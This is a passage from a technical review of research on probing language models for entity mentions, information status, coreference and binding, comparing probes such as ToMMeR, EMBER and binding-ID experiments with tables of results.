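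Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling*, applied the method to labelling. For a text of *n* tokens, the attention weights form an *n* × *n* table with zeros above the diagonal. With two copies the table is 2*n* × 2*n*, and it divides into four blocks:

| Vectors computed for | Attention to the first copy | Attention to the second copy |
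|---|---|---|
| First copy | The token itself and earlier ones | None |
| Second copy | Every token | The token itself and earlier ones |

The bottom left block gives each token in the second copy access to the whole text. With *k* copies, the last copy has *k* − 1 such blocks and one ordinary causal block. Kukić and colleagues took the vectors from the last copy and fine-tuned seven models from the Gemma, Mistral and Qwen3 families, again with a simple classifier and no CRF.

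These are the F1 scores for Mistral-7B, which had the highest average. "Slots" are details such as dates in requests to a bank or hotel.

| Task | Text once | Text twice | Text five times | Text once, mask removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.779 | 0.937 | 0.938 | 0.937 |
| Restaurant reviews | 0.725 | 0.838 | 0.833 | 0.832 |
| Event words | 0.698 | 0.749 | 0.778 | 0.763 |
| Slots | 0.696 | 0.799 | 0.803 | 0.802 |
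| Average | 0.724 | 0.831 | 0.838 | 0.833 |

The first column shows results for the unmodified model, fine-tuned on the same tasks. Adding one copy raised Mistral's average by 0.11, with gains of 0.08 to 0.15 across the seven models. Further copies added at most 0.015 to any model's average.

Repeating the input also gives the model more computation, which could improve the vectors even without later words. But removing the mask produced almost the same gain for Mistral without lengthening the input. Most likely, both methods help mainly because they provide the text to the right.

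That text includes the rest of the current word. Kukić and colleagues, like Dukić and Šnajder, used only the vector for the first piece of each word. If a tokenizer splits "Oranjemund" into several pieces, an unmodified causal model has to label the name from something like "Or". Transformer-XL's tokens are whole words, so its probe didn't have this problem and would probably gain less.

### A direct test on new and old mentions

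These studies make the hypothesis plausible, but they can't show how much of the *New or Old?* results it explains. Fine-tuning changes the vectors, so the gains could reflect what the models learned to do with later words during training. The labels cover names, opinions, events and slots, which are mostly much shorter than ARRAU's longest mentions, and none of them marks whether an entity is new or old.

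A direct test would run the same new-or-old labelling probe, with the same labels, on frozen vectors from a single copy of each document and on frozen vectors from the second of two copies. Nobody seems to have done this.

Repeating a document complicates the test because it also repeats every mention. By the second copy, the model has already processed "a plant gene" once, and attention heads that detect repeated words could respond to every word. The second copy's vectors might then contain better evidence of boundaries but worse evidence of novelty. Researchers could avoid this by giving the probe each token's vectors from both copies, so that it could use the first for novelty and the second for boundaries.

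They would also need a control for the extra computation. For each token, they could give the model the text up to that token twice and take the last vector. This gives the model a second pass over the text but no later words. Pairing this vector with the one from the single copy would give the control probe an input of the same size.

If the hypothesis is right, the full second copy should beat this control at finding mentions, with a larger gain for spans than for heads. The gain should be greatest for mentions with many words after the head, and close to zero for pronouns.

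## How newer probes find entities and what they count as one

The lack of later words can't fully explain why the labelling probe struggled, because researchers have since found mentions quite reliably in the frozen vectors of causal models. The best evidence comes from *ToMMeR*, which Morand, Tomeh and colleagues published in July 2026 at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference. Their probe, also called ToMMeR, finds mentions but does not classify them as new or old. Its results suggest two more reasons why the probe in *New or Old?* located entities poorly. Loáiciga and colleagues may have probed an unfavourable layer, and their scores may depend on how they defined an entity.

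### How ToMMeR scores a span

ToMMeR computes the probability that a stretch of text is a mention for every stretch of up to 25 tokens. Because it scores each stretch separately, it can identify both "pollen" and "production of pollen" as mentions, which is impossible when each token has only one label.

All of its inputs come from one layer of a frozen language model. Write *z*ᵢ for the vector of token *i* at that layer. The probe computes

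*m*ᵢⱼ = cos(*Q* *z*ᵢ, *K* *z*ⱼ)

*v*ᵢ = *w* · *z*ᵢ.

*Q* and *K* are tables of weights that reduce each vector to 64 numbers. The cosine is 1 when the two shorter vectors point in the same direction, so *m*ᵢⱼ measures how well tokens *i* and *j* match. This measure resembles an attention score, and Morand and colleagues hypothesise that language models mark the tokens of a mention in a way that allows such matching. The second quantity, *v*ᵢ, is a single number for each token.

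To score a span, the probe combines five of these numbers. For "production of pollen", which comes just before a full stop in the plant gene passage, they are:

| Input | For "production of pollen" |
|---|---|
| Match between the first and last tokens | "production" with "pollen" |
| Highest match between the last token and any token after the first | The higher of "of" with "pollen" and "pollen" with itself |
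| Lowest match of the same kind | The lower of those two |
| Value of the last token | "pollen" |
| Value of the token after the span | The full stop |

The probe multiplies each input by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. The last input gives the probe one word of later context. For example, when it scores "gene" as the possible end of a mention, it can use the vector for the next word, "that".

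For Llama-3.2-1B, the probe has 264,198 parameters, about a fifth as many as the LSTM in the labelling probe. Each vector has 2,048 numbers, so *Q* and *K* have 64 × 2,048 weights each, or 262,144 together. The list *w* adds 2,048, and the final step adds the remaining 6.

Morand and colleagues trained ToMMeR on Pile-NER, a set of 45,889 text samples in which GPT-3.5 had marked and classified entities. They used only the entities' positions, not their types. GPT-3.5 had missed many mentions, including nested ones, so after a first round of training they added spans to which the probe had assigned at least a 90% probability of being mentions. They then trained a new probe on the larger set.

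### What the recall and precision figures measure

Morand and colleagues tested the probe on 13 English datasets without training it on any of them. Using layer 6 of Llama-3.2-1B, the probe found 92.6% of the 714,143 annotated mentions. More than half of those mentions come from two large datasets drawn mainly from Wikipedia, and average recall is 88.2% if every dataset counts equally.

The training method favours high recall. Very few stretches of text are mentions, so the researchers gave each true mention extra weight α, equal to the number of non-mentions divided by the number of mentions. If a span has a true probability *p* of being a mention, the output that minimises this weighted error is

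*q* = α*p* / (α*p* + 1 − *p*).

This output is above 0.5 whenever *p* is above 1 / (1 + α). With 99 non-mentions for every mention, an ideal probe would score any span above 0.5 if it had more than a 1% chance of being a mention. High recall is therefore less impressive unless precision is also high.

Precision was only 23.2% when measured against the benchmarks' own labels. But most of these benchmarks label only certain types of entity, such as people and organisations, so many of the predicted spans counted as errors could be reasonable mentions. To check, Morand and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini to judge sampled predictions from two datasets. Based on its judgements, precision was 92.8% on MultiNERD (Wikipedia and news text) and 92.3% on GENIA (biomedical abstracts).

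Five human annotators then judged 1,800 spans without seeing the model's answers. The researchers used their judgements to correct for the model's leniency:

corrected precision = judged precision − (spans only the model accepted − spans only the humans accepted) / spans judged by both.

This gives 92.8% − (63 − 39)/1,200, or 90.8%, for MultiNERD and 92.3% − (80 − 49)/600, or 87.1%, for GENIA. The combined estimate is 89.5%.

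The humans and GPT-4.1-mini agreed on 91.5% of the MultiNERD spans and 78.5% of the GENIA spans. Because both accepted most spans, they would have agreed on about 85% and 72% by chance, so kappa was only 0.45 and 0.24. The published figures imply that the humans rejected about 230 of the 1,800 spans and that the model accepted 143 of these. The model was therefore unreliable at identifying individual bad predictions, but the correction uses only its average error.

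A bigger limitation is the judges' broad definition of an entity. Both the human judges and the model followed instructions based on Wikipedia's definition, "something that exists as itself", which includes numbers, laws and academic disciplines. The estimate of about 90% therefore means that most predictions are entities in this broad sense, but it doesn't show that the text introduces each one as something it can refer back to.

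Probes trained on different language models also found similar mentions. Morand and colleagues measured the overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared predictions divided by the total number of predictions from both probes. The overlap was above 75% for pairs of causal models, except for the smallest Pythia models. The researchers argue that mention detection emerges naturally from language modelling. This may be right, but training all the probes on the same kind of labels would also make their predictions more similar.

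### Mentions are easiest to find in early layers

Morand and colleagues also trained a separate probe on each of the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B. Performance was close to its best after the first layer, stayed fairly steady, and fell noticeably at the last. They suggest that the last layer discards information about mentions in order to predict the next word.

Loáiciga and colleagues used only the last layer. If Transformer-XL follows the same pattern as Llama, they tested localisation at the layer where it was hardest. The model uses the last-layer vector for "gene" to choose between continuations like "that" and a full stop, so the vector may preserve less about the words in the phrase so far.

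For this explanation to hold, the last layer would have to lose evidence of boundaries while keeping evidence of novelty, because the classification probe did well on the same last-layer vectors. It isn't obvious why that would happen, since knowing whether a mention has ended also helps predict the next word.

Other studies show that the best layer depends on both the model and the property. Popovič and Färber found that early layers were less suitable for classifying names by type. For the larger models, they mostly chose layers between halfway and three quarters of the way through. But the last layer can also work well, at least for classification. In the smallest GPT-2, the last of the 12 layers worked best on one of two datasets.

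Koto, Lau and Baldwin (2021), in *Discourse Probing of Pretrained Language Models*, compared the layers of seven older models on seven tasks, such as ordering sentences and predicting how clauses relate. The best layers differed substantially between models. One task was dividing text into clause-like units, which, like locating entities, requires finding boundaries. RoBERTa and the first few layers of BART did best on this task. Overall, GPT-2 was weaker than the encoders, which are models where each token's vector can depend on the words on both sides.

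Researchers could test the layer explanation quickly by training the labelling probe on every layer of Transformer-XL and GPT-2, since each run took at most 20 minutes. If the last layer is the problem, F1 for finding spans should rise at earlier layers while accuracy on new and old mentions stays about the same. No such results seem to exist yet.

### When a sensible prediction counts as an error

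ToMMeR did badly on one of the 13 datasets, ACE 2005, where its recall was only 42%. Morand and colleagues attribute this mainly to different definitions of an entity. ACE includes the article in "the president", while the probe had learned to mark just "president". ACE also marks pronouns, which Pile-NER leaves out.

ARRAU follows ACE's conventions on both points. Suppose a probe applied Pile-NER's conventions perfectly to the plant gene passage and was scored against the six outermost spans from the 2022 data.

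| Annotated span | What the probe would probably mark | Exact match? |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers | researchers | no |
| they | nothing | no |
| a plant gene that prevents the production of pollen | plant gene | no |
| The gene | gene | no |
| a plant | plant | no |
| itself | nothing | no |

Its F1 would be 0, even though it had located every phrase in the table that contains a noun. With exact matching, a difference in annotation rules can look like a complete failure to find entities.

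This mismatch did not affect the labelling probe, because Loáiciga and colleagues trained it on labels from ARRAU, so it could learn to include articles and pronouns. Two other features of those labels are harder to learn. The span data leaves out nested mentions and gives non-referring phrases the same "outside" label as verbs and prepositions.

In the invented sentence "The gene is a breakthrough in the study of pollen", the phrase "a breakthrough in the study of pollen" is non-referring because it describes the gene and doesn't introduce another entity. "The study of pollen" does refer to something, and no larger mention contains it.

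| Phrase | A sensible prediction | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| The gene | old | old |
| a breakthrough in the study of pollen | new | not a mention |
| the study of pollen | part of the phrase above | new |

The probe predicted two mentions, got one right and missed another, so its F1 is 0.5. With a different verb, the sentence becomes "The gene led to a breakthrough in the study of pollen". The breakthrough is now a new entity, and the study of pollen drops out of the data because it is nested inside that mention. The same two predictions are now both correct, so F1 is 1.

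To get both sentences right, the probe must identify where each noun phrase begins and ends and whether it refers to something. The evidence of reference comes before the phrase, in "is" and "led to", so a causal model could represent it, but a simple probe might not be able to extract it.

This could explain many of the false alarms in the 2022 error analysis, but it has a limited effect on the score for finding heads. The probe's F1 on that task was 0.89, with a recall of 0.91, so even if every false alarm were a reasonable phrase that the annotators had excluded, F1 would rise only to about 0.95. The definition matters for spans too, but its effect there is hard to separate from the difficulty of finding the exact boundaries.

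Two French corpora show how much the definition can change the number of mentions in similar texts. Both belong to a 2026 competition in coreference resolution, the task of finding mentions and grouping those that refer to the same entity. As Novák, Konopík and colleagues (2026) explain in *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution*, LitBank-fr consists mainly of novel excerpts from Democrat. But its annotators marked only selected kinds of entity, including people, places, vehicles and times.

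*Closing the Gap at CRAC 2026* (2026) reports how many mentions an adapted language model predicted in each corpus.

| Corpus | Annotated mentions per 100 tokens | Predicted mentions per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 27.9 | 19.9 |
| LitBank-fr | 13.6 | 22.3 |

The annotated mention density is twice as high in Democrat as in the other corpus, but the model predicted nearly the same density in both. It seems to have used similar criteria for mentions in each, so it predicted too few in Democrat and too many in the other corpus. The comparison is rough because the annotated figures come from the training texts and the predictions from the development texts. Density also doesn't measure whether the predicted mentions were in the right places. In the three English corpora, predicted and annotated densities were within about 5% of each other.

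### Encoders have no consistent advantage

If the main obstacle were not seeing later words, encoders, which do see them, should be clearly better at finding mentions. Morand and colleagues tested this indirectly by adapting ToMMeR to several datasets and adding a classifier for entity types. Together, ToMMeR and the classifier had about 7 to 8 million trainable parameters. The table gives the best F1 score for each kind of model on the full task of finding and classifying entities.

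| Dataset | Best Llama model | Best encoder |
|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003, news | 0.868 | 0.873 |
| OntoNotes, mixed genres | 0.817 | 0.854 |
| MultiNERD, Wikipedia and news | 0.933 | 0.926 |
| GENIA, biomedical abstracts | 0.701 | 0.678 |
| NCBI, names of diseases | 0.821 | 0.773 |

Encoders did better on two datasets and Llama on three. This is evidence against a large disadvantage for causal models, but the encoders were BERT and RoBERTa, which are roughly a tenth the size of the smallest Llama model in the comparison. Models of equal size might give a different result. The datasets also mostly mark names and technical terms, which rarely have long endings like "that prevents the production of pollen".

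We therefore can't determine from ToMMeR why the 2022 probe failed on spans. ToMMeR shows that a small probe can find many entities in a causal model's vectors, but under a definition that leaves out pronouns and usually articles. It would be more informative to train ToMMeR on ARRAU, keep the nested mentions, and compare its scores on heads and spans at every layer.

### Finding entities is also the bottleneck for names

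Popovič and Färber found a similar gap between finding entities and classifying them. Their system, EMBER, pairs the attention-based boundary probe with a second probe that predicts an entity's type from a token's hidden state. The table gives F1 scores with GPT-2 XL.

| Dataset | Classifying, given the correct span | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003, news | 0.955 | 0.942 |
| OntoNotes, mixed genres | 0.927 | 0.839 |
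| BC5CDR, chemicals and diseases | 0.989 | 0.755 |
| WNUT2017, new and emerging names | 0.611 | 0.398 |

The finding scores for the first two datasets appear to come from separate candidate spans, not from running the system on whole texts, so they probably aren't comparable with the scores for the other two. The gap between finding and classifying entities is clearest on BC5CDR. Telling chemicals from diseases was almost trivial once the probe had the correct span, but finding the spans was much harder. The full system scored 0.751, almost the same as finding alone.

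EMBER also suggests that hidden states may not be the best place to look for boundaries. Across seven models, finding names improved with the total number of attention heads. More than doubling a model's size without adding heads made almost no difference to the full system's score on OntoNotes. The system scored 0.765 with Pythia-410M and 0.766 with Pythia-1.4B, which both have 384 heads. It scored 0.791 with Pythia-2.8B and 0.789 with Pythia-6.9B, which both have 1,024.

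A probe that receives only hidden states, like the one Loáiciga and colleagues used, may therefore miss evidence in the attention weights. But Morand and colleagues tried a version of ToMMeR using a simple weighted sum of attention scores. It found 94% of the annotated mentions, but its judged precision was 44%, compared with 92% for the version based on hidden states. EMBER's boundary probe had a hidden layer with up to 4,096 units, so attention weights may be useful only when the probe can combine them in more complex ways than a weighted sum.

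### A trained system finds most exact spans

A system trained end to end can learn annotators' definition of a mention much better than the 2022 probe did. Hou (2021), in *End-to-end Neural Information Status Classification*, fine-tuned two copies of the encoder RoBERTa, one to find mentions and the other to classify their status. Fine-tuning could adjust the vectors in both copies to suit the task, whereas a frozen model's vectors stay fixed.

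Hou's system finds mentions by checking every possible span in a sentence. It places a marker before and after each span, runs the marked sentence through the model, and uses the vectors of the two markers to decide whether the span is a mention. A 24-word sentence has 300 possible spans (24 × 25 / 2), so this takes far more computation than a probe. Like ToMMeR, the system can keep nested mentions.

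On the 50 news texts that Markert and colleagues annotated, the system's F1 for exact spans was 0.921. Extracting every noun phrase from an automatic parse gave an F1 of 0.721. Its precision was 0.671, meaning that about a third of the parser's noun phrases did not match an annotated mention. Even a system designed to identify grammatical phrases therefore needs to learn which ones count as mentions.

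Hou also reports an F1 of 0.908 on a shared-task test set that appears to come from the ARRAU data. Loáiciga and colleagues used the official split from an ARRAU shared task, and their best probe scored 0.76 for finding spans. The comparison is rough because the sets of mentions may differ and Hou's system had several advantages, including access to later words and fine-tuning. But ARRAU's definition of a mention is probably consistent enough for a model to learn, so vague labels alone can't explain the probe's low score.

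Hou's system also did worse on long mentions, with F1 falling to 0.834 for those of more than ten words. About 10% of the mentions in the news texts were this long, and 80% of those referred to entities that the text never mentioned again, while 89% of the mentions of recurring entities had fewer than six words. This supports the idea that new spans are hard to find because they are often long.

Hou's second model assigned each mention to one of eight classes: old, new and the six kinds of mediated mention. Its accuracy was 0.851 on the annotated mentions. On the mentions that the first model found, overall F1 was 0.783. Dividing this by the first model's score of 0.921 for finding mentions gives 0.85, so the system classified the mentions it found about as accurately as annotated ones. The same calculation gave a similar result for the 2022 probes.

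For Hou's system, though, classification had become the harder part, with eight classes to choose from. Errors in finding mentions took 0.08 off a perfect score, and wrong status took off another 0.14. Having to find the mentions still lowered F1 more for new mentions, from 0.873 to 0.771, than for old ones, from 0.903 to 0.870.

Hou's classifier reached an F1 of 0.903 on old mentions without receiving the preceding text. It received only the sentence containing the mention and one extra token that indicated whether an earlier mention had exactly the same wording. A high score on old mentions therefore doesn't require a record of every entity in the text, which makes it more plausible that the 2022 classification probe relied partly on repeated words.

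*The Elephant in the Coreference Room* (2025), a study of French fiction, is closer in design to the labelling probe. The researchers found mentions with LSTMs and a CRF on top of vectors from CamemBERT, a French encoder. F1 for exact spans was 0.934 on the test set and 0.921 when they held out each text in turn for testing and trained on the rest. So an LSTM and a CRF can find spans well under favourable conditions. But these LSTMs processed the text in both directions, and the mentions in LitBank-fr are short. Mentions of recurring entities average 1.5 words, according to Novák and colleagues.

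### Prompted models also do better when given the mentions

Researchers can also ask a language model to mark entities in its written answer. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Le and Ritter that did this for coreference. The models were competitive with trained systems when the prompt included the mentions and they only had to group them. When they also had to find the mentions, they did worse than trained systems but better than older rule-based systems.

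Part of this gap may come from differences in what counts as a mention. The same work describes a later manual evaluation in which models often seemed to resolve references correctly despite scoring poorly on standard benchmarks. For example, a model that groups "president" with "he" has resolved the reference, but it loses credit if the annotators marked "the president".

A prompted model's answers can also understate what its vectors contain. With five-shot prompting, GPT-2 XL had an F1 of 0.396 for finding and classifying names in news text. Popovič and Färber's method, EMBER, reached 0.851 by training probes on the same model's frozen states and attention weights. But most of that difference came from the amount of labelled data. In a five-shot test, EMBER also scored 0.396 with GPT-2 XL, and with the larger GPT-J it scored 0.349, compared with 0.501 from prompting.

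More recent language models have come closer to traditional systems at coreference resolution but had not caught up by May 2026. Ten systems entered a competition organised by Novák and colleagues, which covered 27 datasets in 19 languages. Four of them used large language models, three with fine-tuning and one with a few examples in the prompt. The traditional systems still performed better, although the organisers expected language models to challenge them soon.

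## Whether hidden states tie a later mention to an earlier one

The vector for "itself" in the plant gene passage might reflect a link to the plant, or only that words like "itself" nearly always refer back to something. A probe could correctly label the mention as old in either case.

If a model connects the two mentions, it could do so in at least two ways. It could keep a record for each entity, like one of Heim's file cards, and mark every mention with the record it belongs to. All mentions of one entity should then have something in common that separates them from the other mentions in the text. Or the model could compute the link only when a prediction depends on it, by matching the later mention against earlier ones. This only requires the right pair to match better than the alternatives.

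### Picking out what a pronoun refers to

In *Probing for Referential Information in Language Models*, Sorodoc, Gulordava and Boleda (2020) tested whether the last layer of Transformer-XL links a pronoun to its antecedent, an earlier mention of the same entity. Their probe had to find an antecedent among the 60 tokens before the pronoun. It was given the pronoun's position but not the positions of any other mentions. Every pronoun in the data had at least one antecedent within those 60 tokens.

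The probe transforms each token's vector and compares the result with the pronoun's, which is at position *t*:

*o*ᵢ = max(0, *W* *h*ᵢ + *b*)

*p*ᵢ = exp(*o*ᵢ · *o*ₜ) / Σⱼ exp(*o*ⱼ · *o*ₜ).

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability that token *i* belongs to an antecedent. The probe was right for 75.9% of pronouns, while a rule that looks for an earlier copy of the same pronoun was right for 61.3%. In 92.6% of cases, the probe chose a word from a mention of some recurring entity. Any single word from a correct mention counted, so this probe could do well without finding mention boundaries, even though the later labelling probe located mentions badly.

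Accuracy fell when the 60 tokens also contained pronouns for other entities. The last column shows the accuracy of choosing among the pronouns at random.

| Pronouns for other entities | Probe | Random pronoun |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 100% |
| At least one | 73.8% | 32.0% |
| One with the same number | 65.3% | 26.6% |
| One that is the same word | 49.1% | 20.3% |
| One with the same gender | 48.6% | 15.7% |

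Accuracy was also low, at 53.1%, when the pronoun was plural and the probe chose a singular noun phrase. Such a choice can be correct, since "them" can refer to "the audience". In another text, a servant girl of the high priest sees Peter in a yard, and the probe linked "him" to the priest rather than Peter. Grammar clearly accounts for much of the probe's accuracy, but the probe stays well above chance even when neither number nor gender can determine the referent.

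A second experiment tested for something closer to a stored record. Sorodoc and colleagues trained a probe to make the vectors of two pronouns similar if the pronouns referred to the same entity anywhere in a document. Among pairs of identical pronouns at similar distances, the vectors were more similar when both pronouns referred to the same entity. But distance affected similarity more than identity did, and mentions of different entities often had more similar vectors than distant mentions of the same one.

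They measured the overall separation with the silhouette coefficient,

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*),

where *a* is a pronoun's average distance to the others for its own entity, and *b* is its average distance to those for the closest other entity. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none. Transformer-XL averaged 0.03, and 0.01 in documents where two entities shared a pronoun. Values below 0.25 usually count as a null result.

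This is evidence that Transformer-XL, a 2019 model, doesn't store a record for each entity, at least in its last layer. The antecedent results are consistent with the model computing the link between a later mention and an earlier one when it is needed. However, the probe does the matching itself, so its success doesn't show that the model also does it.

### Reading an entity's state from its mentions

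A useful record would also contain facts about the entity, which would have to change as the text goes on. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) looked for such facts in BART and T5, two older models whose encoders process text in both directions. They fine-tuned the models on two kinds of simple text and then froze them. Alchemy texts describe beakers of coloured liquid and then give instructions to drain, pour or mix the liquid. TextWorld texts come from a generated game with objects such as doors, chests and keys.

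The probe received each entity's location in the text. In Alchemy it used the vectors for the beaker's opening description, and in TextWorld the vectors for all mentions of the object. It then classified statements about the entity's final state, such as whether a chest was empty.

| | Alchemy | TextWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Entities with every fact correct, T5 | 75.5% | 96.9% |
| Assuming that nothing changed | 62.7% | 74.1% |
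| Guessing each entity's most common state | 32.4% | 81.8% |
| Whole situations with every fact correct, T5 | 14.3% | 53.8% |

In Alchemy, the information about a beaker's state was specific to that beaker's description. Predictions from vectors in another beaker's description were barely better than guessing the most common state. But in TextWorld, using mentions of a different object lowered accuracy by only one to three points, so facts about a chest could be read almost as accurately from mentions of a key.

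Li and colleagues also changed the vectors in Alchemy. They took one text in which the first beaker is emptied and another in which the second is emptied, and copied the vectors for the second beaker's description from the second text into the first text. With the mixed vectors, 75.4% of the instructions that T5 generated made sense if both beakers were empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unmixed texts.

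The Alchemy results support a stored record for each entity, while the TextWorld results support a more diffuse representation. The kind of record found in Alchemy depends on the model reading in both directions, as T5 does, so that a later instruction can change the vectors for a beaker's first description. Causal models like GPT-2 and Llama would have to store any update on later tokens.

### Entities known from training

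Sakata and colleagues tested whether causal models separate entities that share a name and group together different names for the same entity. "Georgia", for example, can be a country or a US state, while "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby" are the same team. They used 164,516 sentences that mention 7,877 real-world entities. They repeated each sentence in the input and took the vector for the last token of the name in the second copy, so that the vector could also reflect the words after the name.

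To score the separation, they averaged each entity's vectors and assigned every vector to the closest average, which gives each entity a cluster. Purity is the share of a cluster that belongs to its most common entity, and inverse purity is the share of an entity's mentions that fall in its own cluster. F1 combines the two, as it does precision and recall.

Suppose there are ten mentions of Georgia the country and ten of the state. If eight of the country's vectors and one of the state's are closest to the country's average vector, the country's cluster has a purity of 8/9, or 0.89. Inverse purity is 8/10, and F1 is about 0.84.

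They then measured F1 at different levels of difficulty and took the area under the resulting curve. A shared name counted as harder if it referred to several entities about equally often, and an entity with varied names counted as harder if those names were spelt very differently. In the best layer of each of five models, including GPT-2, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, the area was about 0.8 to 0.9 for shared names and 0.66 to 0.8 for varied names. The models did worst on names with almost nothing in common, such as "Saski Baskonia" and "Taugrés", two names for the same basketball team, for which F1 was 0.5.

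Context was essential. For Llama-2-7B, the score for shared names rose from 0.38 at the input to 0.87 at layer 8 of 32, and the score for varied names rose from 0.30 to 0.81 before falling in later layers. A linear probe trained to name the entity reached an F1 of around 0.9, so a weighted sum can nearly separate the entities. Performance peaked about a fifth of the way through the models. Probes on the last layer, like those of Loáiciga and colleagues, may therefore miss information about identity that is easier to read in earlier layers.

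Sakata and colleagues first reduced each vector to 20 numbers, because even random vectors seem to form perfect clusters when they have thousands of numbers. They used linear discriminant analysis, which chooses the directions that best separate the labelled entities, so the method itself helps produce the clusters. But fastText vectors scored much lower after the same reduction, so the method can't explain the whole result.

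The bigger limitation is that the mentions come from separate sentences. No earlier sentence introduces Georgia, so the model must recognise it from training and from the words around the name. In Prince's terms, the study concerns hearer-old entities. It is evidence that the model's weights store a record of well-known entities, but not that the model keeps a record of an entity the text has just introduced or links later mentions to it.

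### Regenerating a name from one vector

If the vector for a name's last token contained a complete record of the entity, the model should be able to produce the whole name from it. Before the work on ToMMeR, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) tested this with names from news text in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*. They gave the vector to the same model as an input, followed by a second vector that they had trained, with the model frozen, to make it write out the name.

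The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly. When the input also included the original text, Phi-2 reproduced 93%. For random three-token sequences, the figures were 9% without the text and 19% with it, so the models treat names differently from arbitrary strings.

The models' ability to reproduce a name from one vector depended more on how often the name occurred in training data than on its length. They could produce familiar names this way, but they needed the text to recover many rare ones. Some failures were sensible, such as "Yangon" for "Rangoon", which is the same city. Others lost part of the name, such as "Peter Huber" for "Guenther Huber". This suggests that models store a record of familiar entities and compute a link when needed for unfamiliar ones, which a text is more likely to have to introduce.

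Morand and colleagues also applied the method to words that aren't names. In a sentence where Gaston Julia and Mandelbrot meet and "the latter" speaks, Phi-2 produced "Mandelbrot" from the vector for "latter". It also produced "Mandelbrot" from the input-layer vector for "latter", which contains nothing about the rest of the sentence. The model had the sentence available to copy from, so it could have found or guessed the name while writing its answer. The example therefore doesn't show whether the hidden state for "latter" was tied to the earlier mention of Mandelbrot.

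### How models attach facts to entities in a text

Better evidence about newly introduced entities comes from research on binding, the way a model keeps track of which attribute belongs to which entity. Suppose a text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To say where Bob lives, the model has to connect him with Thailand, not France, and it can't have learned that connection in training.

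Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models add a matching tag, which they call a binding ID, to each name and its country. If *k* is the number of the pair, then

vector for the name = *f*(name) + *b*ₖ

vector for the country = *g*(country) + *d*ₖ.

The first terms represent the particular name and country, and the second terms are the tags. When a question mentions Bob, the model searches for the country whose tag matches Bob's.

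They tested this by changing vectors in LLaMA-30B, a 2023 model. They first replaced the vectors for one country with those for the country in the same place in another text. The model then answered as if the person lived in the new country's capital. Next they changed the signals that encode each token's position, moving the two names past each other. This hardly affected the answers, so the model wasn't just matching each name to the nearest country.

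The most direct test changed only the tags. Averaged over many texts, the second country's vector minus the first country's should leave only the difference between the tags, because the particular countries average out:

Δ = *d*₂ − *d*₁.

Adding Δ to the first country's vector and subtracting it from the second's should swap their tags. The researchers did this for countries, names, and both at once, and scored the answers against the original text.

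| Tags swapped | Accuracy for the first person | Accuracy for the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping one set of tags made the model confuse the two people almost every time, and swapping both sets restored the right answers. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. Tags from other tasks also worked. In texts with three people, accuracy was 0.88 with tags from the original task, 0.71 with tags from a task about coloured shapes, and about 0.3 without valid tags. But Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task where the model used a different method.

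These results support a combination of the two accounts, in which the model stores a tag when it processes each name and attribute, then computes the link when a question requires it. (ToMMeR's matching step assumes that a similar mechanism links the tokens of a single mention.) The results are weaker evidence of how the model links the second "Bob" to the first, because the question repeats the name and the model could just match the word.

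### Position, names and pointers

In a later paper, *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and found that tags based on order are not enough in longer texts. They ran each model on two prompts, each listing people and what they love, and copied the vector for the last token of the second prompt into the first, just before the model retrieved its answer.

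In one example, the first list pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and the question is about Tim. The second list puts Ann second and pairs her with pie, and the question is about Ann. After the vector is copied, the model's answer shows what kind of information the vector contained.

| Information in the copied vector | Answer from the first list |
|---|---|
| The second place in the list | jam |
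| The name "Ann" | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | pie |

The models used all three. In a list of 20 people, place worked well at the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle. A formula that combined all three matched Gemma 2 2B's answer probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. A formula that used only place scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating every answer as equally likely.

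When Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied a pointer to "cod" into a prompt that didn't contain the word, the model did not answer "cod", but it did when they copied the vector from one layer later. So at the earlier layer the vector held information for finding the answer, but not yet the answer itself. This strongly supports the view that the model computes the link when it is needed. It also fits the finding in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* that a vector doesn't consistently hold the contents of every box.

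### An index for each entity

The closest thing to a stored record for newly introduced entities comes from Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*. They used short generated stories about three entities with up to four attributes each. In one story, Brad was born in Paris and lives in Houston, and in the next sentence "he" is fond of London but dislikes Detroit. The story then moves on to Gary.

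The researchers used the vector for each city to predict the entity's index, which is 1 for Brad and 2 for Gary, and the relation's index, such as 1 for birthplace and 2 for current home. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, a linear method predicted both almost perfectly from two to five dimensions of the vector. The signal was strongest in the middle layers. Moving a vector along these dimensions changed the models' answers in the expected way, while random changes had little effect.

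"London" therefore has Brad's index even though its sentence refers to him only as "he". But all of Brad's cities come before Gary is mentioned, so counting the people introduced so far would give the same index. The result is therefore not good evidence that the model linked the pronoun to Brad.

In another test, a nurse lives in Singapore and a CEO in Canada, and later sentences give the sex of "the person living in Singapore" and "the person living in Canada". Dai and colleagues identified the right person from the vector for a word like "female" with an accuracy of 0.95 when the answer matched gender stereotypes and 0.94 when it didn't. The later sentences don't repeat "nurse" or "CEO", so the model can't match those words, but it could match "Canada" and copy the index stored there. That would still link the two mentions, though only through a repeated word.

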